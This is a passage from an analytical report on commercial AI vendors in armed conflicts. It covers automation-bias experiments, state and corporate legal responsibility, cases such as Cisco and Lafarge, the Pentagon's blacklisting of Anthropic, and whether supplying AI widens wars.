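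*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) directly measured the effect of wrong advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft for up to ten seconds and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. They could then change their answer after receiving advice from either an AI or a human analyst. The comparison group was 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. After adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the cadets followed the AI's wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent.

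Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This seems too high because, judging by the trial numbers, the figure appears to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right.

In a third experiment, 81 Australian officer cadets each watched 12 short clips and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips had labels like those an AI would add, and some of the labels were wrong. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the labels made no significant difference. The cadets knew beforehand that the labels could be wrong, and with so few participants the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

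Civilian research is more mixed. *Man and machine*, a 2026 review of AI in the courts, cites an experiment in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, though they may often have made the same decisions without it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs, which fits the military results.

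None of these experiments reproduced wartime conditions. A cadet who judges ten aircraft in a quiet room has more reason to think about each one than an officer who must clear hundreds of targets overnight. Kahn and colleagues add that staff following an army's procedures could trust the software more than it deserves, even if no individual is biased. Knowing how often officers overrule the software would also not settle who or what caused a particular strike, because a rejection rate of one in twenty could mean either that the software is very good or that officers are hardly checking its proposals.

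Software can also cause strikes without changing any officer's judgement. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with a system that produces 50 a day. Even if officers assessed every target carefully, there would still be many more strikes.

Even after months of leaks, it is hard to separate the software's part in the Minab school strike from the officers'. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people, because the reviewers had outdated information and may never have asked for a comparison of old and new satellite images. Bloomberg later reported, according to EconoTimes, that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, that Maven included it among the recommended targets, and that some staff trusted Maven too much. Both accounts could be true if someone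 failed to update a record, the software passed the mistake on, and nobody caught it.

### Whose act it is in law

The law avoids much of this difficulty because a state is responsible for an act if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Verfassungsblog (2024) notes that the UN commission that drafted these rules did not make factual causation a basis for responsibility. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs counts as conduct of the state, and Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) applies this to the Israeli, Russian and Ukrainian armies when they fight with the help of AI. The refinery strike is therefore Ukraine's act, even if the officer gave little thought to the route.

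Ukraine would not necessarily have broken the law, because a refinery that fuels an army can be a military objective, and hitting the canteen by mistake is not automatically a violation. In the Minab case, by contrast, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime.

A company's conduct is normally its own, but under Article 8 it counts as a state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A separate rule covers companies that exercise governmental powers, and GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025) discusses that rule for cyber operations. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had paid, armed and trained the Contra rebels and helped choose their targets.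 The court still held that the rebels' abuses were not American acts, because the United States did not have "effective control" of the operations in which they happened. The court confirmed this standard in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia.

In the refinery example, the rules would work roughly as follows:

- If the vendor sells its software to Ukraine under an export licence, the sale remains private.
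- If the Pentagon pays the vendor to deliver the software, the delivery may be an American act. Ukraine's later use of it is not.
- If the vendor's engineer in Kyiv changes the route on a Ukrainian officer's orders, that work may count as Ukraine's act, even though the company is American.
- If an American official instructs the company to plan a raid on this refinery, the planning is an American act.

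A government that can switch off a service does not necessarily control each strike that relies on it. The White House could order a speed limit for drones using Starshield, and that limit would be an American act, but the drones flying under it would still be on Ukrainian missions.

King Stubb & Kasiva's *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence and the Law of State Responsibility* argues that networks of agencies and companies increasingly strain these standards. The main problem is proof. An official's instruction to a vendor would be in classified messages, so it is about the hardest link in the example for an outsider to establish. A state's duty to "ensure respect" for the Geneva Conventions does not require proof of such an instruction, and Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) points out that this duty extends to the conduct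 of companies under the state's jurisdiction.

### Whom the victim accuses

Moscow could blame the image company, the software vendor, Washington or NATO immediately after a strike, much as its state media have blamed Palantir. Such accusations can be wrong, as Moscow probably was when it blamed Britain for the 2022 Sevastopol attack.

Attackers also deny things that their own staff know. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that the military's first assessments indicated within a week that it had hit the Minab school. According to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), President Trump had tried to claim otherwise, but the military's preliminary findings contradicted him.

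One view is that this uncertainty restrains retaliation, since a government does not want to hit the wrong country and needs evidence to persuade its allies. There is some support for this in Europe, where governments that suspected Russia of being behind fires at arms companies mostly responded with investigations and arrests, though the small scale of the damage may also explain their response. Russia's restraint toward the United States is weaker evidence. The American role in the refinery raids was secret for months, but Russia had been calling the United States a direct participant since 2022. It did not attack American territory before or after the leaks, so doubt about who was helping can hardly explain its restraint.

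The opposite view is that uncertainty invites retaliation because an angry government can blame any supplier it likes. Iran's attacks on Amazon fit this view better, because Iran could allege military use without proving it, and Amazon could not easily disprove the claim without revealing who used the buildings. But Iran was already bombing the Gulf, so at most, uncertainty made Amazon a more convenient target.

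Better evidence does not reliably lead to retaliation. Washington did not threaten force even where it had its clearest evidence against the Chinese image suppliers. Proof seems to matter most to a government that wants a reason not to retaliate, because it can always ask for more evidence.

### Better records, and why armies resist them

The most useful record would be the officer's own judgment, written down before the software made its proposal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this for human oversight generally. It also recommends written reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and audits of a sample of approvals to catch rubber-stamping. If the officer in the refinery example had sketched a northern route and then approved the software's southern one, investigators would know from the record that the software had changed the plan. Small Wars Journal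 also calls for rules on who may override a system and how staff record their disagreement with it.

These steps take time, and armies buy the software to save time. Bloomberg reported that Maven cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes.

An army could make tampering with its logs detectable without publishing them. Each night it would compute a digital fingerprint of the day's log, a short code that changes if anyone edits an entry, and give the code to a neutral body. An inquiry that later obtained the log could use the code to check whether anyone had altered it. The code would not reveal the log's contents, though it could not show whether the officers had logged everything.

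Inquiries need consent as well as records. The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, provided for in a 1977 treaty, can investigate only if the states involved agree. Russia withdrew its general consent in 2019, and the United States and Israel never joined the treaty.

Without an outside inquiry, the attacker investigates itself. In the Minab case, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026) relays CNN's report that the Pentagon's targeting platform contained warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The warnings were a useful record, but the public learned of them only because three people talked. Cohen reports that military leaders put off a standard review of the intelligence for months. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reports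 that in October the Pentagon was planning to withhold its report until after the midterm elections.

Embarrassment is only part of the reason for such secrecy. Russia could learn from the refinery raid's logs which of its batteries Ukraine had located and how the software chose a path around them. It might also learn that a foreign officer had supplied the coordinates an hour before launch, which it could use to argue that the officer's country had joined the war. Ukraine and its supplier would therefore both have good reason to keep those logs secret, or not to keep any.

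## How vendors can be held to account

It is hard to take a vendor to court because the records that would show what it contributed to a strike are usually secret. Vendors can also be held to account through contracts, licences, investors and employees. These routes require much less proof, but they only work if someone in a position to use them is willing to act.

### Terms of service and audits

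A vendor can enforce its terms of service and only has to satisfy itself that the customer broke them. Microsoft did this in 2025 when it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit. The people a customer harms cannot enforce the terms because they never signed the contract. A vendor can also give up its power to enforce them, as Google and Amazon reportedly did in Project Nimbus.

A vendor could learn more from an audit if the auditor could find the military work among everything else. *In the Line of Fire*, by four lawyers at the firm Mayer Brown (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), suggests that companies label military workloads or run them on separate infrastructure. The lawyers want to make civilian data centres less likely to become targets, but the labels would also help an auditor. They concede that many companies cannot currently separate the work, for example when a ministry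 buys the same commercial product as everyone else. A label also reveals little about content, since a payroll and a list of targets could both be marked "military".

### Export licences

A supplier state can refuse an export licence without proving that the customer has committed a crime. EU governments must refuse a licence for military equipment if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use it in serious violations of the law of war.

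Campaigners can sometimes challenge an export licence in court. In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court ordered the government to stop exporting parts for F-35 fighter jets to Israel. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that judges could not make that decision themselves, but gave the government six weeks to reassess the licence. Britain's High Court rejected a similar challenge in June 2025 and left the matter to ministers.

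Those cases were about aircraft parts, which are easy to list on a licence. A cloud subscription often needs no licence, so campaigners would have no licensing decision to challenge.

### The UN Guiding Principles and the Albanese report

Under the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should look for harm connected to their business. A company that causes or contributes to harm should stop and help to repair it. If the harm is only linked to its products through a customer, the company should use whatever influence it has over that customer to reduce the harm. Anyone can invoke the principles, but no court enforces them. The EU's 2024 due-diligence directive makes parts of them binding, but it does not cover the distribution of weapons and other export-controlled products once a government has authorised the export.

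Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territory, applies these principles in *From Economy of Occupation to Economy of Genocide* (2025). She accuses dozens of companies of profiting from Israel's occupation and from what she calls genocide in Gaza. She names Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, for their cloud and AI services, and finds "reasonable grounds" to believe Palantir supplied Israel with military software. She asks the companies to end these relationships, and asks the International Criminal Court (ICC) and national courts to investigate the companies and their executives.

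She wrote that she had informed more than 45 of the companies beforehand and that 15 had replied. Few answered the accusations in public. The arms maker Lockheed Martin said that its foreign military sales were transactions between governments. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told employees that using the word genocide about Gaza was deeply offensive to many Jewish people, and called the UN "transparently antisemitic". Neither reply addresses what the companies' products did. But the report does not link any particular cloud service to a particular strike, so its evidence of complicity is much weaker than its evidence of business relationships.

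On 9 July 2025, six days after Albanese presented the report, the United States imposed sanctions on her. Secretary of State Marco Rubio cited her work with the ICC and what he called threatening letters to American companies. Albanese could not fine or sue anybody, so the sanctions punished her for making accusations and asking others to act on them.

### Civil suits after Cisco v. Doe

In 2011 members of Falun Gong, a Chinese spiritual movement, sued the American network company Cisco. They alleged that Cisco had designed a surveillance system called Golden Shield for the Chinese authorities, who used it to find believers and then tortured them. Such work would involve a vendor much more closely than renting out storage does. According to the complaint, Cisco promised in its marketing to adapt the system to the campaign against Falun Gong, and its engineers in San Jose kept supporting and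 upgrading it.

The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American federal courts over violations of international law. In *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al*, decided on 23 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that courts may not create new claims under this law. They reasoned that such suits always risk interfering with foreign policy, and that only Congress should decide whether to allow them. Plaintiffs therefore cannot sue a company for assisting a violation unless the violation itself is grounds for a claim. The ruling leaves in place three claims that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century, for piracy, offences against ambassadors and violations of safe conduct, but none of these covers an air strike.

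One plaintiff also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. Eight justices agreed that this law does not cover people who only help a torturer.

The justices did not decide whether the allegations were true, and after 15 years the case had never reached a trial. A Palestinian family with excellent proof that an American cloud service had contributed to an unlawful strike would now face the same obstacle. The ruling also weakens plaintiffs in settlement negotiations. The Supreme Court majority notes that few plaintiffs had won a final judgment under the 1789 law, but many more had obtained settlements, some worth millions of dollars.

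David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues who backed the plaintiffs in a brief, wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026). The title is a fair summary for human rights suits in federal courts, but vendors can face other kinds of suit. In December 2025 Ukrainian civilians sued Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser in a Texas state court over chips found in Russian weapons. They allege negligence, so they have to show that the companies were careless about where their chips went and that this carelessness led to the plaintiffs' injuries. The second part will be very hard to show for a chip that passed through several resellers.

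Government funding can also make a vendor harder to sue, even though it increases the supplier state's responsibility for the supply. In 2007 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against Caterpillar, whose bulldozers Israel had used to demolish Palestinian homes. The United States had paid for the bulldozers, and the court did not want to judge American foreign policy. Auterion could make the same argument about the guidance kits that the Pentagon bought for Ukraine.

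### What a company must know: the Lafarge case

The French cement company Lafarge paid armed groups in Syria, including Islamic State, to keep its plant open during the civil war. French courts used the case to explain how much a company must know about a partner's crimes to share legal responsibility for them.

An appeals court had dropped a charge of complicity in crimes against humanity because Lafarge only wanted to keep its plant running. The Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, overturned this in its *Decision* (2021). It held that an accomplice need not belong to the criminal group, share its plan or approve of its crimes. The accomplice need only know that the group is committing or will commit such crimes, and that their help makes those crimes easier to commit. The wish to do business is a motive, which is legally irrelevant.

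The evidence of what Lafarge knew came largely from its own records. According to the minutes of a September 2013 security meeting, it was becoming difficult to operate without negotiating, directly or indirectly, with groups on international terrorism lists.

On 13 April 2026 the Paris Criminal Court convicted Lafarge and eight people on a separate charge of financing terrorism. *An unprecedented verdict* (Kiefer and Lavite, 2026) reports that the court found payments of €5.5 million and again treated awareness as sufficient proof of intent. The court also rejected the defence that the Syrian subsidiary was a separate company, because the parent controlled it in practice. That finding should matter to any vendor whose local staff know more than headquarters does. Lafarge's former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, was sentenced to six years in prison, according to JusticeInfo.

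Kiefer and Lavite, who work for two of the organisations that brought the case, call the verdict historic. But the case was slow, having begun with the organisations' complaint in 2016, and the fine was small for the company at €1.125 million, the legal maximum. Lafarge agreed to pay about $778 million in the United States, where it pleaded guilty in 2022. The French court refused compensation to former employees. The complicity case, which would matter more to an AI vendor, was still pending in June 2026, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *You Can't Hide, You Can't Run* (2026).

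Suppose a French company hosts an army's target database. Its managers discuss UN findings that the army is deliberately bombing hospitals, notice the hospitals' coordinates in the database and renew the contract. Under the 2021 ruling, their knowledge would be fairly easy to prove, and saying that they only wanted the revenue would not help them. If they had only read general accusations against the army in a newspaper, a prosecutor would have a much weaker case.

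Lafarge's situation was also worse because the organisation it paid had a purely criminal purpose. The Court of Cassation said that knowingly paying millions to such an organisation is enough for complicity. An army has lawful purposes too, even if some of its units commit crimes, so a prosecutor would have to connect the vendor's service to the crimes more closely. French judges have begun to examine that connection for surveillance technology. In 2021 they charged the company Amesys and several executives with complicity in torture over a system sold to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya.

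Other courts require more than knowledge. At the ICC, an accomplice must have acted for the purpose of helping the crime, as Verfassungsblog's *Setting It in Stone* (2026) explains. An executive who knew about the crimes but cared only about the contract might therefore be convicted by a court in Paris but acquitted at the ICC. The ICC can try executives but not companies.

### Investors and employees

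Investors can sell their shares for any reason. In October 2024 the Norwegian asset manager Storebrand sold its stake in Palantir, worth about $24 million, because it feared the company's work for Israel might breach the law of war. A year later Palantir's share price was roughly four times as high.

Larger funds could have more influence, but they also have more to lose. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the ethical rules that can require the country's sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest, to sell shares. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that these rules might force the fund to sell Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. Norway was willing to apply them to smaller companies, but the big cloud vendors made up too much of the fund to sell.

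Employees have had somewhat more success. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind today's Maven system, and Google let the contract expire. Palantir then took over much of the work, so the protest mainly changed which company did it. Google has since become less tolerant of such protests, dismissing about 50 people after sit-ins against Nimbus in April 2024. In 2025 it also dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

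Employees have probably contributed most by providing information. Without insiders, neither journalists nor Microsoft's own reviewers would have learned what they did about Unit 8200's archive. Every other means of holding vendors to account also depends on such information.

### Gaps in the rules

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that companies supply or armies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its drafters argued that the law of war was better suited to such systems. But the law of war mostly addresses those who fight, and does not require vendors to test their products or keep technical records. European law will therefore require more documentation for software that sorts job applications than for software that sorts targets. A general-purpose model must still meet the Act's civilian rules if its maker also sells it to civilians, but those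 rules do not govern how an army uses it.

Classified contracts create a second gap in accountability, because secrecy can defeat even a good lawsuit. Five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, for planning the flights on which the CIA allegedly took them to be tortured. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 2010 because a trial might have exposed state secrets. Planning a drone's route for a government agency is similar work, so a lawsuit against an AI vendor could fail for the same reason.

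Vendors that cannot see how customers use their products are harder to blame, and a rule that makes liability depend on knowledge may encourage them not to look. Microsoft has a good commercial reason not to read its customers' files, since it promises them privacy. But not reading them also means the company will seldom have the kind of knowledge that led to Lafarge's conviction. Some legal systems treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a prosecutor would have to show that the company suspected misuse and chose not to check.

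### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government blacklisted the American AI company Anthropic after it insisted on limits to military use of its model, Claude. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to a court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused.

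President Trump and Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. They ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

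The government designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have so far split on them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that one designation was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she pointed to the Pentagon's continued efforts to work with the company, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The same court had earlier refused to suspend that designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning for that refusal, which weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against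 judges managing military AI purchases during a war.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

Nobody in this dispute denies that a company may refuse to sell to the government, including Thayer (2026), who sides with the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He objects to a vendor selling an essential product while keeping control over lawful uses of it, because commanders then cannot be sure that it will work when they need it. This is a serious concern, which Ukrainian drone crews who lost speed on Starshield would recognise. It would justify choosing another supplier, but it does not obviously justify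 telling every defence contractor to avoid the company for unrelated work.

Anthropic's two limits were also narrow. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans would not have prevented the collection of Palestinians' phone calls, and a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not stop an officer from approving a bad target that the software proposed. If limits this narrow can get a company blacklisted at home, other vendors will hesitate to propose broader ones.

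### The risks to vendors and their staff

As Hickey and colleagues explain, the ICRC requires three things before a vendor's employee counts as taking a direct part in hostilities and loses a civilian's protection from attack. The act must be likely to harm one side's military or to kill, injure or damage protected people or objects. It must cause that harm directly, or be part of a particular operation that does. And its purpose must be to help one side at the other's expense. For the kinds of work in this war, the likely results are:

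- An engineer in London who maintains a general data platform keeps her protection, because her work is too far from any particular harm.
- An engineer in Kyiv who adjusts tonight's drone routes to avoid a particular air-defence battery probably loses his protection while he does so.
- A company pilot who flies a reconnaissance drone to find a missile launcher for an imminent strike takes a direct part in the fighting.

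An engineer who improves a target-recognition model is harder to classify. The ICRC generally considers producing weapons too remote from the fighting for a civilian to lose protection from attack, but Hickey and colleagues warn that an aggressive adversary may argue otherwise. Even an engineer who keeps that protection may lawfully be killed in an attack on the command post where he works, if the attacker does not expect excessive civilian harm. A civilian who does fight can also be tried for it after capture, because he lacks a soldier's immunity.

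Hickey and colleagues advise companies to consider publishing the "red lines" they will not cross for government customers, and to train employees to be careful in public statements. Vendors are often careless in such statements. Shield AI's press release about its sorties in Ukraine was good marketing, but Russia could cite it as evidence against the company's staff. Publishing red lines has looked riskier since the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic.

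Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so a data-centre operator in the Gulf has to buy separate cover. Since 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks and to specify how the insurer and client will decide who was responsible. Very large claims can depend on that decision. After a 2017 cyberattack that Western governments blamed on Russia, insurers refused to pay a $1.4 billion claim from the drug company Merck because they considered the attack an act of war, but American courts sided with Merck. An insurer would also want to know which of a vendor's buildings are used for military work, and a vendor with classified contracts may not be allowed to say.

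Governments that buy or host a vendor's services may ask it to keep working during attacks. According to Hickey and colleagues, some US government contracts require essential services to continue in a crisis, so the vendor cannot use the war as an excuse to stop. A host state may also take over a data centre, restrict access to it or suspend payments. The vendor might have a claim under an investment treaty, but many of these treaties contain national security exceptions. US agencies can promise to cover a supplier's losses only in narrow circumstances, such as when they have designated a risk "unusually hazardous". A vendor may therefore have to bear much of the cost of an attack that its government customer attracted.

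### Should governments decide?

The vendors' best reply to their critics is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how armies use weapons. When Microsoft employees objected in 2019 to a contract to supply headsets to the US Army, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered that the company would not withhold technology from "institutions that we have elected in democracies". The Trump administration made the same argument against Anthropic. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying that military authority belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

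There is a strong argument for letting a vendor's own government, rather than the vendor, decide how its tools are used in war. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off funds and courts can hear cases, however imperfectly. Nobody elected Elon Musk to decide whether Ukraine could attack the Russian fleet. A company acting on its own moral judgment may also refuse a justified defensive operation or favour one ally over another.

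The argument is much weaker when the customer is a foreign government. American voters did not elect the governments of Israel or Ukraine and cannot remove them, and the people of Gaza do not vote in American or Israeli elections. Leaving the decision to the supplier's elected government works only if that government makes one, and it may never review the sale of an ordinary cloud subscription. A vendor cannot claim US government approval for a use that the government did not know about.

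Vendors have good reason not to judge every operation by customers such as Israel and Ukraine. Both countries are democracies with their own courts, and an American company with a veto over their wars would have far too much power. But this does not justify supplying a customer regardless of what it does. A company that refuses to assist in serious violations of the law of war is not conducting its own foreign policy, because its home state has already accepted that law.

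Vendors also selectively apply the principle that their own elected government should decide. Those that help with Ukraine's deep strikes, which the Pentagon opposes, would at least ask the government for a clear answer if they really believed in that principle. When Google and Amazon accepted the Nimbus terms in 2021, they reportedly gave Israel a stronger guarantee than the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic in 2026.

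## What the cases show about whether commercial AI spreads wars

The six cases cannot prove whether commercial AI spreads wars, because we cannot observe how, for example, the war in Ukraine would have gone without Palantir. We can still use them to compare how adversaries treated AI vendors and other suppliers, and to examine whether a war reached any country because of a vendor.

| Case | Product and vendor | Supplier state | What the adversary said | Force used, and where | What else could explain it |
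|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir in Ukraine | Strike-planning software (Palantir) | United States | State media accused Kyiv of using it to hit civilians | Strikes on data centres in Kyiv | A general campaign against Ukraine's digital infrastructure |
| Starlink, imagery and US intelligence | Satellite internet (SpaceX), images (Maxar), targeting software (Palantir) | United States | Commercial satellites may be legitimate targets | Jamming in Ukraine; a cyberattack on Viasat that spread to NATO countries | The military value of cutting Ukraine's communications |
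| Drone autonomy and European factories | Guidance software and drones (Auterion, Helsing and others) | Germany, United States | A list of 21 companies, which Medvedev called potential targets | Suspected sabotage in NATO countries, none confirmed at a listed site | The drones' range; a wider campaign against aid to Ukraine |
| Cloud services in Gaza | Cloud and AI (Microsoft, Google, Amazon) | United States | Very little about the cloud contracts | No known attack on a vendor by the armed groups fighting Israel | Those groups' short reach; American bombs as a bigger grievance |
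| Gulf data centres | Cloud (Amazon) | United States | The centres served enemy militaries | Drones and missiles in the UAE and Bahrain | Iran was at war with the United States and already bombing the Gulf |
| Suppliers on the other side | Images (Chang Guang and others); chips (Nvidia) | China; United States, which banned the chip exports | Washington accused Chang Guang of directly supporting Houthi attacks | None, only sanctions | China's power; Washington's habit of sanctioning private suppliers |

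### Threats and attacks

Adversaries have threatened vendors far more often than they have attacked them. Russia first warned in 2022 that commercial satellites might become targets, but it has not destroyed any. CSIS's *How Can the U.S. Government Safeguard Commercial Satellites from Threats?* notes another warning in March 2024, about satellites that support American military activities.

The threats were also poor predictors of attacks. The Viasat attack came months before the first warning about satellites, and Iran hit Amazon ten days before Tasnim published its list of companies. The fires in Europe mostly hit companies that Russia had not named. The main exception is Iran's warning of 31 March. Iran struck Amazon again the next day, but by then it had been at war with the United States for a month.

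Inside Ukraine, Russia has been much less restrained. Besides bombing data centres, it tried to jam Starlink early in the war. The Heritage Foundation's *Russia Threatens Commercial Satellites Providing Support to Ukraine* repeats SpaceX's account that some terminals near the fighting lost service for hours at a time, and that the company wrote a software update to get around the jamming. Engineers at an American company were working directly against Russian electronic warfare, but neither the United States nor Russia treated this as a fight between them.

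### The routes to a wider war

No adversary openly attacked a supplier state over AI in any of the six cases. The American research organisation RAND has looked at why Russia held back. Frederick, Charap and colleagues, in *Pathways to Escalation in Ukraine*, written early in the war, observed that Moscow had not yet responded directly in any substantial way to Western help, even though that help had led to the deaths of many Russian soldiers. Frederick, Cozad and Stark (2023), in *Escalation in the War in Ukraine*, then identified three likely reasons for Russia's restraint:

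- It feared NATO's military power and how NATO would react.
- It worried about wider international reactions, and above all about losing China's support.
- It thought it could still achieve its goals without taking greater risks.

RAND inferred these reasons from how Russia and Ukraine had behaved, so they are informed guesses about what Russian leaders were thinking. None of them depends on whether the West sends software or artillery shells.

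The belief that Russia can still win is the least secure of the three restraints. Frederick and colleagues thought Russia was most likely to escalate if battlefield losses seemed to threaten the regime. AI tools could therefore increase the risk of the war spreading to their suppliers by working well, for instance if raids planned with PRISMA crippled Russia's oil industry. The risk would be the same if conventional missiles did that damage.

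Only Iran openly attacked a vendor's property in a third country. It had started bombing the UAE and Bahrain the day before, so Amazon's data centres were additional targets in countries the war had already reached.

Sabotage is the most common route in the table, but it was growing well before Russia published its list in April 2026. According to CSIS's *Russia's Shadow War Against the West*, Russian attacks in Europe nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, and the main targets were transport, government, critical infrastructure and industry. According to a RUSI report summarised in Euromaidan Press' *Russian shadow war is escalating* (2026), one of Moscow's aims is to make support for Ukraine more expensive, and railways are especially vulnerable. Attacking a railway that carries shells serves that aim at least as well as attacking a software office. Such attacks may also continue after the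 war. In *Managed Disorder*, Shapiro, Charap and colleagues (2026) expect a ceasefire that leaves Russia, Europe and America in an open-ended, low-grade confrontation.

Russia could also arm the supplier's enemies, as Putin suggested in 2024. It did give Iran intelligence in 2026, but the two countries were already partners, and there is no evidence that Palantir or Starlink was the reason. *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine* (Allison, 2025) points out that Russia needed its weapons for its own army and had even turned to Iran for more. Russia could retaliate more easily by sharing satellite data than by sending missiles, because it would keep a copy of the data.

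Sanctions did not lead to force in the one case where an adversary relied on them, the American measures against Chinese image suppliers.

### Does AI supply add a new risk?

If supplying AI were dangerous in itself, we would expect adversaries to attack AI vendors sooner or harder than comparable suppliers. The cases show little sign of this. Russia's list included a carbon-fibre maker but not Helsing or Auterion, and the WB plant that burned made pumps.

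Amazon is the best evidence on the other side, because Iran targeted it repeatedly. Amazon was probably unusual because of where its buildings were. A missile factory normally stands in the supplier state, where an attack would mean war with that state. Cloud companies put data centres wherever their customers need them, including in small countries with weaker protection, which creates a kind of target that missile sales do not. An attack on a data centre in a country that the war had not yet reached would be a clearer test of the danger.

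### Is it ordinary arms supply?

The view that AI is just another form of arms supply fits most of Russia's behaviour. Russia denounced HIMARS launchers, long-range missiles and commercial satellites in much the same way, but did not openly attack NATO territory over any of them.

Allison's study of public statements from February 2022 to January 2025 helps to explain this. He draws on the Cold War scholar Alexander George, who described a "basic rule of prudence" under which neither superpower attacked the other's forces. Allison finds that Putin and Western leaders took the same rule seriously in Ukraine. Short of attacking Russian forces, Western governments increased their help to Ukraine in small steps. Software updates suit this approach well because each one is small and outsiders seldom notice it.

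The main weakness of this view is that it leaves out control after delivery, such as the Starshield speed limit. That control strengthens Russia's argument that Washington shares responsibility for particular strikes, although Russia has not acted on the argument so far.

### Does AI supply make wars safer?

In Ukraine and Gaza, AI mostly added to the weapons that the United States was already sending. It did not replace American troops, because they were not going to fight in either war. According to Allison, President Biden ruled out sending forces to Ukraine on the eve of the invasion, to avoid a possible nuclear war. The two cases therefore do not fit very well with the argument that a government has less need to send soldiers if it can help an ally with software. That argument is still a good one in general, since George's rule was meant to prevent clashes between soldiers.

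A related argument is that hidden help is safer than open help. Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars*, a history of covert intervention from the First World War to occupied Iraq, that leaders conceal their part in foreign wars to keep those wars limited. Other major powers almost always find out, but if they keep quiet too, neither side comes under public pressure to retaliate.

Carson's most striking evidence is from the Korean War. Arbitter's *Book Review* (2020) recounts that Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots for two years, and that American officials helped hide it. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* explains that a rival may also read the secrecy as a sign that the intervention will stay limited. Lawfare's review mentions another of the book's cases, weapons supplied to Shiite militias in Iraq, which is closer to AI supply because the outside power sent equipment. The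 Korean case shows that secrecy and restraint occurred together, but it is harder to show that secrecy caused the restraint, since both superpowers had other good reasons to avoid a general war.

In Ukraine, the American officers in Wiesbaden behaved much as Carson would expect, but Russia did not keep quiet in return and has accused the United States of direct participation since 2022. Vendors fit his argument even less well, because they seek publicity. Shield AI announced its sorties in a press release, and Auterion's joint venture showed its drones at the German chancellery. If secrecy were essential, this publicity should have been dangerous, yet Russia has not openly attacked the United States or Germany. Supplying software may be too far below Russia's threshold for an open attack to need hiding. Private companies may also serve part of the purpose that secrecy served in Korea, because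 a government can admit that the help exists but attribute it to a company, though this is much less believable when the Pentagon is paying for it.

### Do adversaries choose by cost and cite AI afterwards?

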